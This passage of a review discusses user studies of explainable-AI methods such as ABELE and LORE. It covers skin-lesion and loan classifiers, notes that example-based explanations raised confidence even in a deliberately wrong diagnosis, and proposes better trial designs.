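The Pisa group has reported since 2021 that ABELE's example images increase trust in a classifier of skin lesions. Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2023), in *Improving trust and confidence in medical skin lesion diagnosis*, give the results of a survey of 156 people, about a quarter of whom had studied medicine or dermatology. The survey had ten cases, each with four steps:

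1. Look at an unlabelled image with two exemplars and two counter-exemplars, and choose between two diagnoses.
2. See the black box's diagnosis of an image and rate your confidence in it from 0 to 100.
3. See ABELE's explanation and rate your confidence again.
4. Rate how much the examples helped and how much you trust them.

In the first step, participants with medical training were right 91% of the time and the others 79%, while guessing would have given 50%. But everyone saw the examples, so we can't tell from the survey how much the examples helped. The medical experts may have recognised many lesions without them. The others may have done well by choosing the diagnosis whose example images looked most like the lesion, which requires no understanding of the disease or the classifier.

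The second and third steps do allow a comparison with and without the explanation. The black box's diagnosis was right in nine cases. In the sixth, the researchers deliberately used a wrong diagnosis, with example images to match. These are the average confidence ratings:

| Diagnosis shown | Experts: before | Experts: after | Others: before | Others: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (nine cases) | 73.2 | 80.7 | 68.9 | 77.1 |
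| Wrong (one case) | 39.2 | 61.8 | 54.4 | 76.3 |

The explanation raised confidence most when the diagnosis was wrong. Before seeing it, people without medical training were 14.5 points less confident in the wrong diagnosis than in the right ones. Afterwards, the gap was less than one point. Among the experts, the gap shrank from 34 points to 19.

One misdiagnosed case is weak evidence, and a low starting score leaves more room to rise. But this result still undermines the paper's use of higher confidence as a sign that the explanations help. It could occur even if ABELE worked correctly, because an accurate explanation of a wrong diagnosis should contain images that the classifier puts in the same wrong class, and these can look like supporting evidence to a viewer.

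Metta and colleagues also conclude that experts lost trust in the system after receiving the wrong advice. The experts' average confidence fell from 78 in the first five cases to 64 in the last four. But nobody told them that the sixth diagnosis was wrong, and the later cases may have been harder to judge. On the seventh case, the experts' confidence before the explanation was 94, their second-highest initial score in the survey. Showing each participant the cases in a different random order would have separated the effect of the mistake from the difficulty of the cases.

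Both groups found exemplars more helpful than counter-exemplars. Metta and colleagues suggest this is because the classifier had eight classes. A counter-exemplar shows what one other class looks like but leaves six unexplained. With only two classes, as in the loan example, counter-exemplars might be more useful.

The XSPELLS paper used an algorithm in place of readers, but it states that a study with users is still necessary. It also notes that automatic measures of explanations agree only moderately with human judgements.

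### Testing wrong advice and weak explanations

Clinical studies of other explanation methods have used designs that could answer more of these questions. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays, some with one of three types of explanation and some with none. Both the AI's advice and its explanations could be wrong, so the study could test how people responded to each kind of error. Explanations in words led to over-reliance. This is a reason for caution about the Doctor XAI participants' request for explanations in ordinary language, since people may believe an explanation more readily when it is easier to read.

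Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues measured trust, reliance and performance separately when ten sonographers estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. The model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations reduced it further to 14.3 days, but this improvement was not significant, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than without. An average can therefore hide people whom the explanations mislead. A study also needs a condition with the prediction alone, because otherwise researchers could attribute the much larger effect of the prediction to the explanation.

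Such evidence is also scarce for methods other than LORE. In *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) write that researchers have proposed many methods for clinical decision support but have not evaluated them enough in real medical settings.

A trial of LORE's rules for tabular data could start with a prediction task. Each participant would see the black box's decision on one applicant, with LORE's rules, an anchor or no explanation, and then predict its decisions on altered versions of that applicant. The German credit applicant would suit this task because the anchor and LORE's counterfactual rule give opposite predictions if the loan amount falls to 800. Participants should be allowed to answer "don't know", so that researchers can distinguish a rule that people can't apply from one that leads them to confident but wrong predictions.

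A second task could test the counterfactual rules by asking participants to change the applicant's record so that the black box reverses its decision. The researchers should include some rules that don't reverse the decision and record whether participants notice. If the trial is also meant to show whether loan officers make better decisions, it needs applicants who are known to have repaid or defaulted, including some for whom the black box's prediction was wrong.
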